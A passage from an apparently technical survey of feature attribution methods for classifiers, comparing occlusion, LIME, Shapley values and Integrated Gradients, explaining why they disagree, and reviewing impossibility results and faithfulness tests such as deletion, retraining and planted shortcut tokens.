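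| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | All eight masks, averaged over orderings |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | The straight line from the baseline to the input |

The methods nearly agree on x3, which has its own term in the formula. Its gradient is 2, a rate of change, and multiplying that by the feature's value of 0.9 gives the 1.8 that every other method reports. The other differences concern the 3 that x1 and x2 produce together.

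Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values use only inputs in which each feature is either fully present or removed. As the LIME example showed, x1's score is then 3 times the share of the weight that falls on cases with x2 present, and x3 ranks first when that share is below 0.6. The share is 1 for occlusion, 0.62 for LIME at a width of 1, 0.56 for LIME at a width of 1.5, and 0.5 for Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both use slopes, so squaring x1 in the formula affects their scores. For a term x1ᵃ·x2ᵇ, the gradient times input score is the term's value multiplied by a for x1 and by b for x2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero divides both scores by a + b, so they sum to the term's value. With a = 2, b = 1 and a term worth 3, gradient times input gives x1 a score of 6 and x2 a score of 3, while Integrated Gradients gives them 2 and 1.

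A different baseline would change the scores again, as the earlier example with (1, 0, 0) showed, and so would a different output. Suppose the classifier converts f into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(f − 3)). The Shapley values for this probability are about (0.28, 0.28, 0.24), so x3 drops from first place to last. It drops because the probability curve is nearly flat where f is 0, and adding x3 there raises the probability by only 0.18. The gradient ranking stays the same because the conversion multiplies all three slopes by the same factor.

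### Where the methods have to agree

An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

f(x) = h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hn(xn)

In an additive model, f(x) = Σ hi(xi), replacing feature i with its baseline value x′i changes the output by hi(xi) − hi(x′i), whatever the other features are. Occlusion, Shapley values and a LIME regression that uses this baseline therefore all return this difference, regardless of LIME's kernel width. Integrated Gradients returns it too, because the slope for feature i depends only on xi, and integrating that slope from x′i to xi gives the same change. If these four methods share a baseline and an output, and approximation error is negligible, only interactions between features can make them disagree. Gradient times input can differ from them even without interactions if the output is nonlinear in a feature. For f = x1² at x1 = 1 with a baseline of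 0, it gives 2, while the other four give 1.

Koenen and Wright tested neural networks on simulated additive data and concluded that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". In one simulation, the outcome was X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, and X2 averaged 2. Integrated Gradients gives X2 an average score of about 2 with a baseline of zero, but about 0 when the baseline is the average input. For a case where X2 is 2, the feature could rank first under one baseline and last under the other, although both attributions describe its effect correctly.

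Koenen and Wright therefore compared how each feature's scores varied over 1,000 test cases, using a correlation that ignores constant shifts. They trained 200 networks on 12 features for each setting. When numerical columns were standardised and each category had its own zero-or-one column, scores from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods correlated strongly with the true effects. Without standardisation, methods with a zero baseline did worse on non-linear effects, and using the feature averages as the baseline fixed this. On the COMPAS data, most methods' scores for a given feature also rose and fell together across defendants, even though the methods ranked the features differently for individual defendants.

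The simulations are good evidence that baselines matter, but they don't show that baselines are the main cause of disagreement in general. The simulations had no interactions or correlated columns, so little apart from the baseline could make the better methods disagree. In the table above, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share a baseline and still rank different features first.

The gradient did badly in these simulations because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every case, so the gradient can't show how the contribution varies. In a further simulation, only 10 of 20 columns affected the outcome. When the effects were linear, the gradient identified those columns almost perfectly, while methods with a single baseline did so less accurately.

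### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all fit a linear model g to the classifier f around one input. Each method chooses the g that minimises

average of loss(f, g) over inputs drawn from a neighbourhood

The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which compares either the outputs of f and g or their slopes.

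| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Input plus normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The same, with numbers ever closer to 1 | Slopes |
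| LIME | Input with random features removed, LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Input with random features removed, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous columns. The slope-matching rows follow because a linear model has constant slopes, and the constant that best matches a varying slope in squared error is its average. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are both based on such averages. DeepLIFT doesn't fit this scheme.

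Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation has a large error and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it.

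For the three-feature function, occlusion's scores (3, 3, 1.8) predict the output exactly when all features are present or one is missing. When both x1 and x2 are missing, they predict 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, while the true output is 1.8. Scoring each feature by what it adds to the baseline alone gives (0, 0, 1.8). These scores are exact when at most one feature is present, but they predict 1.8 instead of 4.8 when all three are present. With any three scores and a constant, at least one of the eight predictions is off by 0.75 or more.

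The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood can consist of inputs of no practical interest. Two sensible neighbourhoods around the same input can give conflicting explanations, as the two LIME widths show, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

An attribution method does well when the test changes inputs in the same way as the method itself. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimated life expectancy from 20 columns. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second group with similar scores. They then altered the lowest-ranked features, which should hardly affect the output if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, the second group did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and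 SmoothGrad did best.

The two groups differ even on a linear model. The gradient and SmoothGrad return its weights, while the other five methods return each weight times the feature's value. Han and colleagues require an explanation to recover the weights, so for continuous columns they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. Koenen and Wright instead hold that an ideal score is proportional to weight times value, and find the gradient unsuitable for measuring contributions. These researchers agree on what a linear model computes but disagree about whether an explanation should describe the model's sensitivity to a feature or the feature's contribution to the output.

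### Three choices behind removal methods

*Explaining by Removing* classifies 26 methods by how they remove features, which model output they examine, and how they summarise the results for each feature.

An attribution method can explain the classifier's error instead of its prediction. Suppose a high income lowers an applicant's predicted risk of default, but the applicant defaults anyway. SHAP gives income a negative score because it lowered the predicted risk. LossSHAP, a variant that explains the error on one prediction, also gives income a negative score, but because it made the prediction less accurate. If the applicant had repaid, SHAP's score would still be negative, but LossSHAP's would be positive because income made the prediction more accurate.

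LIME's regression can produce several of the summaries, depending on how it weights the masks. If it counts only the full input and the copies with one feature missing, it returns occlusion's scores. With KernelSHAP's weights it returns Shapley values, and with equal weights it returns the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features. In the three-feature example the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, because the interaction involves only two features. They differ when three words add 3 to a score only if all are present. Each word then gets 3 from occlusion, 1 from the Shapley value and 0.75 from the Banzhaf value.

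RISE, a method for images, scores each feature by the average output when that feature is present. If each feature is present half the time, the scores for the three-feature function are (2.4, 2.4, 2.55). A fourth feature that the function never used would score 1.65, so a large RISE score doesn't mean that a feature matters.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee tested how much explanations depend on how features are removed and how the effects are summarized. They trained boosted trees to predict from 12 census columns whether a person earns over $50,000, then compared explanations for 256 people across all 30 combinations of six removal methods and five summaries. RISE's summary differed most from the others, while Shapley and Banzhaf values were fairly close. Replacing missing columns with fixed defaults or uniformly random values gave very different scores from the other removal methods. Drawing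 the missing values together from one real record gave almost the same scores as drawing them separately for each column, so either the columns were only weakly related or the model didn't use the relations.

SHAP and LIME usually differ on tabular data both in how they remove features and in how they summarize the effects of removal. The size of the gap between their attributions alone can't show which difference is responsible.

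### Correlated columns and unrealistic inputs

When features are correlated, the choice of removal method can greatly change the attributions. Suppose two columns always hold the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a classifier's score is 11·x1 − 10·x2. On every real record this score equals x1, so no test on real data could distinguish the classifier from one that returns x1. For the record (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are 5.5 and −5, while the conditional ones are 0.25 each. The gap would grow without limit if the weights grew in size but still summed to 1. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider a reported Shapley value underdetermined unless the researcher also states the value function.

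Training constrains a classifier only where there are data, but LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients each evaluate it on a different kind of unrealistic input. The gradient is computed at the real input, but it still measures the effect of changing x1 while x2 stays fixed, and here it equals (11, −10). The methods can disagree because the classifier behaves differently across regions that training did not constrain.

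*Explaining by Removing* favours conditional removal, on the grounds that only it makes predictions from partial information obey the laws of probability for the real data. In the census experiment, its approximation of conditional removal came closest to models retrained on each subset of columns. But a retrained model can use the remaining columns differently from the original classifier, so this result is weak evidence of how the original classifier uses them.

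### Preferences for words and positions

In text, a method may favour certain words or positions regardless of the task. Kamp and colleagues tested this with randomly labelled datasets of three kinds: sequences of periods and commas, random sequences of "table", "the" and periods, and shuffled punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, and accuracy stayed near chance. For each of six attribution methods, they recorded the position of the highest-scoring token. They then measured how far the distribution of these positions was from an even spread over the 20 positions, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1.

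On BERT, the plain gradient's distance from an even spread over positions was between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three datasets, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME. On ModernBERT the gradient's distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.66, so a method's preference for certain positions also depends on the model and the data. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose position preferences differed most from the other methods' was also the furthest from an even spread. The same held for token preferences in four of the six. This gives some support to the idea that an outlying attribution is more likely to be wrong.

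The preferences were mostly weaker when the classifiers had something to learn. Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to detect causal statements, using texts of three sentences in every possible order. Each text contained either three causal sentences or none, and both models classified nearly all of them correctly. An unbiased method should find its top token equally often in each position, since every sentence appears equally often in each. For ModernBERT's causal texts, the distance from this even spread was only 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for PartitionSHAP. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. Such preferences probably explain only a small part of the disagreement on ordinary tasks, but more of it when a text contains little evidence for the classifier to use.

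### Choosing the output of a language model

An ordinary classifier returns a score for each class, but a generative language model used as a classifier writes a label such as "positive". The user then has to choose which number to explain. It could be the label token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities), its probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the gap between the logits of "positive" and "negative".

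Explaining the gap between two logits instead of a single logit can change which word ranks first. Suppose the word "film" raises both logits by 2, while "superb" raises the "positive" logit by 1 and lowers the "negative" logit by 1. For the "positive" logit, "film" ranks first with a score of 2, and "superb" scores 1. For the gap, "superb" scores 2 and "film" scores 0, which better explains why the model chose one label over the other.

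Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE on 120 short factual questions and compared how the prompt's tokens ranked when the output being explained was the logit, the log-probability or the probability. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.57 for the logit and log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and probability.

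A token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, but Integrated Gradients can still rank the prompt tokens differently for each, as in the last figure. At any single point their slopes are proportional, so the plain gradient would give the same ranking for both. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path, and the probability's slopes count for little wherever the token is unlikely. Some of the difference may also be numerical error, because OLMoE switches between internal sub-networks along the path. In a related test, the scores missed their required total by a median of 47% even with 200 steps.

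If the model writes some reasoning before its label, that reasoning becomes an input to the label, and the analyst must choose whether to score it along with the prompt. In Nguyen's experiment, 29% of the attribution went to tokens the model had already generated and 25% to the question. The question also influenced the generated tokens, so its 25% share does not capture its full effect on the label. Scoring only the prompt while holding the generated tokens fixed measures something different, and the resulting ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking.

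### What the choices leave unsettled

Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. The table at the start of this section supports them, since every row is a correct calculation of what its method defines. But their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the disagreement can also depend on the model. If the three-feature function were additive, occlusion and Shapley values would give the same scores, so the gap between 3 and 1.5 for x1 is evidence of an interaction, even to somebody who can't see the formula.

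*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) repeats the more practical worry that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which of the conflicting explanations, if any, to trust. A loan officer who knows that LIME and SHAP weight the masks differently can't tell from that which one to use.

The disagreement matters less when the user has a precise purpose. An engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor drops to zero can use occlusion, and somebody planning a small change to one feature can use the gradient. Neither has to reconcile the result with the other methods' scores, which measure different things. But the classifier doesn't determine how much of the 4.8 is due to x1, because the 3 requires both x1 and x2. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the same total from the same baseline, so choosing between (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 1) means choosing a convention.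 It is also hard to think of a purpose that requires a kernel width of 1 rather than 1.5, even though this choice changes which feature ranks first.

Some disagreement comes from approximation error, which probably explains much of the difference between Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT. More samples or integration steps should reduce this kind of disagreement. They wouldn't reduce the disagreement between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients on the three-feature function, because both are already exact there.

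## What an attribution lets one conclude, and how it is tested

Suppose two scores, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², each depend on a single feature. Both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any method that accounts for the whole difference gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. One therefore cannot conclude from a correct positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the score.

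Interactions can't be the cause, because there is only one feature. The attribution describes the change from the baseline to the input, but the reader wants to know how the function behaves just beyond the input. The gradient does describe that behavior, and it is 1 for f and −1 for g.

### What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this kind of example. Their theorem applies to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

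Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth functions.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves within a small window around its current value. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

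specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the window, which it nearly always does. Second, the model family must include functions that behave in either way inside the window and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

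The proof builds two models that differ inside the window but get the same score. In a one-feature example, the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Inside the window, one model returns x and the other returns 2 − x, so both return 1 at the input. Below the window, each model follows a straight line from its value at 0.9 to 0 at the baseline. By completeness, both get an attribution of 1. If the lines instead reach 6 at the baseline, both get −5. A model can therefore behave in any way inside the window and still get any score. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature separately.

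This result is stronger than Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem because it shows that the explanation fails in the neighbourhood the user asked about, while the theorem shows only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood.

A guarantee that covers the worst-case model is demanding, and trained classifiers may behave better than constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. They considered models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, at the input x = 1, using baseline distributions where X averages 0 and Xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1. In this setting, a complete and linear method gives a score whose sign differs from the slope's in 25% to 50% of cases.

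They also trained ten small networks on each of five tables, including data on wine and credit approval. For 20 inputs per table, they moved each numerical feature by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and which features had an unusually large effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds random noise sometimes did much better, but also failed in many cases. The comparison favours these three methods because both questions are about the model's behaviour near an input, but people often use Shapley values to answer such questions too.

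Bilodeau and colleagues also give a positive result for the gradient. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient perfectly separates models that respond to the change from models that hardly respond. They state this result with one size of change for all differentiable functions, but their proof chooses a size for each function separately. A function can be flat at the input and steep next to it, so a single size works only if there is a limit on how fast slopes can change.

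A user with a precise question can also skip the attribution and run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and no false alarms. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows quickly when several features change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs.

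### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach and defines when an explanation adds information to the prediction. Of the functions that the user considers possible, one set gives the observed prediction at the input, and a subset of these also gives the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that the first set can produce some pattern of outputs that the subset cannot.

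If a model is known to be linear, its prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the function may also have wiggles too small to matter for any decision, the gradient at that point could be the slope of a wiggle, so it is completely uninformative.

Günther and colleagues prove similar pairs of results for other explanations and families of functions:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
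|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with bounded slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Marginal Shapley values | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchors that allow exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |

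The proof for Shapley values uses the fact that they depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. With continuous columns, a randomly drawn record almost never shares an exact value with the input. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to the sampled records, using tiny leaves that leave the Shapley values unchanged. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can do this for only a limited number of records.

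The most surprising negative result is for additive models, where Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly and the main methods agree if they share a baseline. But if the function for income can jump anywhere, one can't infer income's contribution at 40,100 from its exact contribution at 40,000. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

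Anchors without exceptions are informative for trees of any depth, because every input in the region an anchor covers has the same label. The nearest input with a different label is also informative, because every closer input must have the original label.

These theorems cover only conclusions that are certain, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research. An explanation counts as uninformative if functions in the family can match it and still produce any pattern of outputs on the sample, however unlikely training is to produce those functions. The positive results are also weak, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes even one such pattern. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, so the Shapley values for one input may exclude very little. In practice, an attribution supports conclusions about other inputs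 only if one also knows something about how quickly the classifier's output can change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two columns carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each classifier then changes between them, while a fixed ranking must either be wrong about one classifier or leave the two columns unranked.

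*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that separate feature scores can't represent even a simple function with a single group of correlated features, but a score for the group can. Similarly, adding a joint term for x1 and x2 made the LIME surrogate exact in the earlier example.

### Deleting features

Researchers need a way to check attributions on real classifiers, whose inner workings they don't know. The most common tests delete features. Let R be the set of top-ranked features:

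comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

For text, f is usually the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the selected words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The three-feature function f = x1²·x2 + 2·x3 does this at the usual input:

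| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 4.8 |
| x3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| x1 and x3 | 4.8 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients ranks x1 first, and Shapley values rank x3 first. When one feature is selected, Integrated Gradients does better on comprehensiveness and Shapley values do better on sufficiency. Both measurements are right, because removing x1 lowers the score more than removing x3 does, but x3 produces more of the score by itself. When two features are selected, Integrated Gradients selects x1 and x3, gradient times input selects x1 and x2, and each method again does better on one of the two tests.

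Other tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. Faithfulness correlation removes many random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores. The result can depend on the size of the sets. In the example, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.8. Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 3, 3 and 1.8 respectively, so the correlation is −1, the worst possible. Removing two features at a time lowers the output by 3 for x1 and x2 and by 4.8 for the other two pairs, so the correlation is +1, the best possible.

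*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a related test called Faithfulness Estimate and interprets a score of −1 as meaning that the features the explanation marks as important were actually unimportant. That interpretation is unsafe because, as the example shows, exact Shapley values can score −1 when the test removes one feature at a time.

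Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deletion tests fail on the OR function much as occlusion does, because they count the first deleted feature as useless.

The objection to unrealistic inputs also applies to deletion tests. If a sufficiency test reduces a 200-word review to ten scattered words and the classifier's output falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange input. A removal method and a deletion test can therefore share an error, and their agreement can make both seem more reliable than they are.

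### Retraining and randomising

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to avoid testing a classifier on inputs unlike those it was trained on. It replaces the highest-ranked features in every training and test input with an uninformative value, then trains a new classifier on the altered training data. If the attribution found the important features, the new classifier should be much less accurate than the original.

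ROAR measures what information remains in the data, while the attribution describes what the original classifier used. Zhou and colleagues consider a classifier that relies only on x1 when x2 would work equally well. A correct attribution ranks x1 first. After x1 is removed, the retrained classifier uses x2 and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test. The pattern of removed features can also reveal the label, as it did for L2X, and a retrained classifier can learn to use that pattern.

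Julius Adebayo and others proposed two sanity checks in 2018. One replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the classifier on random labels. If an attribution barely changes, it can't depend much on what the classifier learned. But passing is weak evidence, because a method that returned random numbers would also pass.

### Planting the answer

The most direct test is to train a classifier whose important features the researcher already knows. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text by planting shortcuts, made-up tokens that determine the label. They used three kinds:

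- Single token: one token determines the label.
- Token in context: the token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the order of two tokens determines the label.

They copied texts from two film-review datasets and a set of Wikipedia comments, inserted the tokens at random positions, set the labels to match, and added the copies to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. They then trained an LSTM and a BERT classifier on each enlarged dataset. On test texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut, these classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. This is strong evidence that the classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets used the planted tokens.

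The table shows results for the SST2 film reviews. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks first for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two for the other shortcuts. The reviews have about 20 tokens, so random rankings would score roughly 0.05 for the single token and 0.1 for the others.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
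|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

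The special token is BERT's mask token or the LSTM's unknown-word token. Both versions of Integrated Gradients explain the logit, and LIME replaces words with the unknown-word token. The two gradient rows differ only in how they combine the numbers for a token's embedding.

The gradient's norm is almost perfect on BERT but often finds only one of the two tokens on the LSTM. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. A method can also do well on an easy shortcut and badly on a harder one. On longer film reviews, gradient times input found the LSTM's single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut was a token in context. These results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences mean little, but many of the gaps are large.

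Planted tokens are less ambiguous than most natural evidence. A real review contains many words that could support the same label, and the classifier could combine them in ways that no short list of correct words captures. An attribution method's failure to find an obvious planted token is therefore more informative than its success.

Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles could predict the label. A BiLSTM with attention classified over 97% of test reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

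In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and those in the second half were uninformative. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. The network learned the same rule each time, but its attention could look very different after retraining. As in a transformer, each position also holds information from other words, so the classifier may have detected the articles from neighbouring positions. Whether or not it did, the attention weights don't show which words matter.

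On images with planted changes such as watermarks and blurring, SHAP did best of five methods, placing 69% of its attribution on the changed region, which covered 40% of the image on average. The methods often did better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Text attributions have a similar limitation because they score only the words that are present. If a classifier approves a message because it lacks the word "refund", no highlighted word can show this.

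### How far the tests agree

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three tests on one synthetic and four public tables. They explained a logistic regression and a small neural network for each table, using Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with four baselines each, as well as random scores. Each test then ranked these sets of explanations from most to least faithful:

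- PGI adds random noise to the top k features and measures how much the prediction changes.
- The ablation curve perturbs features in order of their attribution and tracks how quickly the classifier's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with those of the others and favours the method closest to the rest.

The rankings had little in common, whichever of three rank correlations Barr and colleagues used.

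They also checked the tests against a known answer by taking correct attributions for a logistic regression and shuffling a growing share of them between inputs, which made the explanations steadily worse. Only the ablation curve's result worsened steadily too. Bottleneck distance didn't reliably reflect the change until about half of the attributions were in the wrong place, and PGI moved up and down. The ablation curve is the best of the three on this evidence, but swapping explanations between inputs is a crude error, and detecting it doesn't show that a test is good enough for choosing between SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

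PGI also depends heavily on its settings. Barr and colleagues used it to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a spam dataset. The best baseline was examples from the opposite class for k up to 11, a sample of training data for k from 12 to 41, and feature medians for larger k. With one kind of noise, random scores did better on PGI than Integrated Gradients with the median baseline.

For text, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) also found that tests can disagree. It proposed judging each test by its diagnosticity, the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. Comparing an explanation with random scores is an easy case, and it doesn't show whether the test can separate two reasonable explanations.

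Tests that work in similar ways tend to agree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark that includes image models, found that tests that gradually change pixels gave similar results to tests that correlate scores with outputs. A benchmark that used only such tests could therefore show a consensus that depends on its choice of tests.

Work from 2026 has done more to explain this disagreement than to resolve it. Shanklin and colleagues wrote eight tests in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs the test uses, what change in the output counts as a good result, and how the results are combined. They conclude that the tests check different claims. For example, comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction depends on the selected words, while sufficiency checks whether those words are enough for the prediction. They also prove that, for a fixed number of features,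 picking those with the largest Shapley values always gives the best result on a version of faithfulness correlation that weights the removed sets as KernelSHAP does. A method can thus score best because the test uses the same definition of importance, so researchers should state the claim before they choose the test.

This explains why comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank x1 and x3 differently, and neither result needs correcting. But it doesn't justify PGI's ranking of random scores above a real method, and the user still has to choose the replacement values and k.

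### Looking for an unknown shortcut

In all the planted tests, the researcher already knows which feature the model relies on, whereas people who check a real classifier usually don't know which feature to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation on models they had trained to rely on a planted signal. None was effective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also appeared to show reliance on a signal that the model didn't use.

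*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models that use a spurious signal with explanations from models that don't, but concludes more optimistically that some explainers may be able to detect an unknown signal. However, a person checking one classifier usually has no version that doesn't use the signal to compare it with.

The shortcut in the newsgroup classifier from the first section was easier to notice, because "Posting" is a visible word with no plausible link to atheism. A shortcut based on sentence length or grammar isn't tied to any particular word, so even a faithful attribution could spread it over the text without making any word look odd. Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to shortcuts made of tokens partly for this reason. Attributions are therefore better at suggesting possible shortcuts than at showing that a classifier has none.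 A user can check a suspected shortcut by changing the feature and running the classifier again.

### What agreement between methods is worth

The tests are imperfect, but agreement between methods is not a reliable substitute for them, as a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues shows. For each model they construct, all complete and linear methods give the same score. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore agree exactly on whatever score the model was constructed to produce, yet that score does not indicate whether the output rises or falls near the input.

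Two methods can agree because they fail for the same reason, and Bastings and colleagues' results include an example. On BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and both ranked the single-token shortcut first in only 29% of SST2 reviews. The cause is probably the layer normalisation that BERT applies to its token embeddings, which makes gradient times input almost zero for every token, as described earlier. Integrated Gradients repeats this calculation at each step, and the score changes too close to the zero baseline for the steps to capture it.

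Bottleneck distance selects the explanation closest to the others, so, as Barr and colleagues note, it will probably select a poor one if most of the candidates are poor. Adding three more versions of one method to the comparison would make that method look better without adding any evidence.

Agreement between two methods is more useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose each method ranks the right word first in 70% of 20-word texts and otherwise picks one of the other 19 words at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right word in 49% of texts and on the same wrong word in about 0.5%, so a word they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same errors, that figure stays at 70%. Real pairs of methods fall in between, and planted shortcuts can be used to measure how often two methods are wrong together.

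Agreement between the gradient's norm and LIME is probably stronger evidence than agreement between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, because the gradient's norm uses slopes at the original text, while LIME uses the classifier's outputs for texts with words removed. If both rank the same token first for a BERT classifier, that is reasonable evidence that the classifier uses that token. Both can still miss the same evidence, such as the absence of a word, and whoever controls a model can make its explanations misleading.

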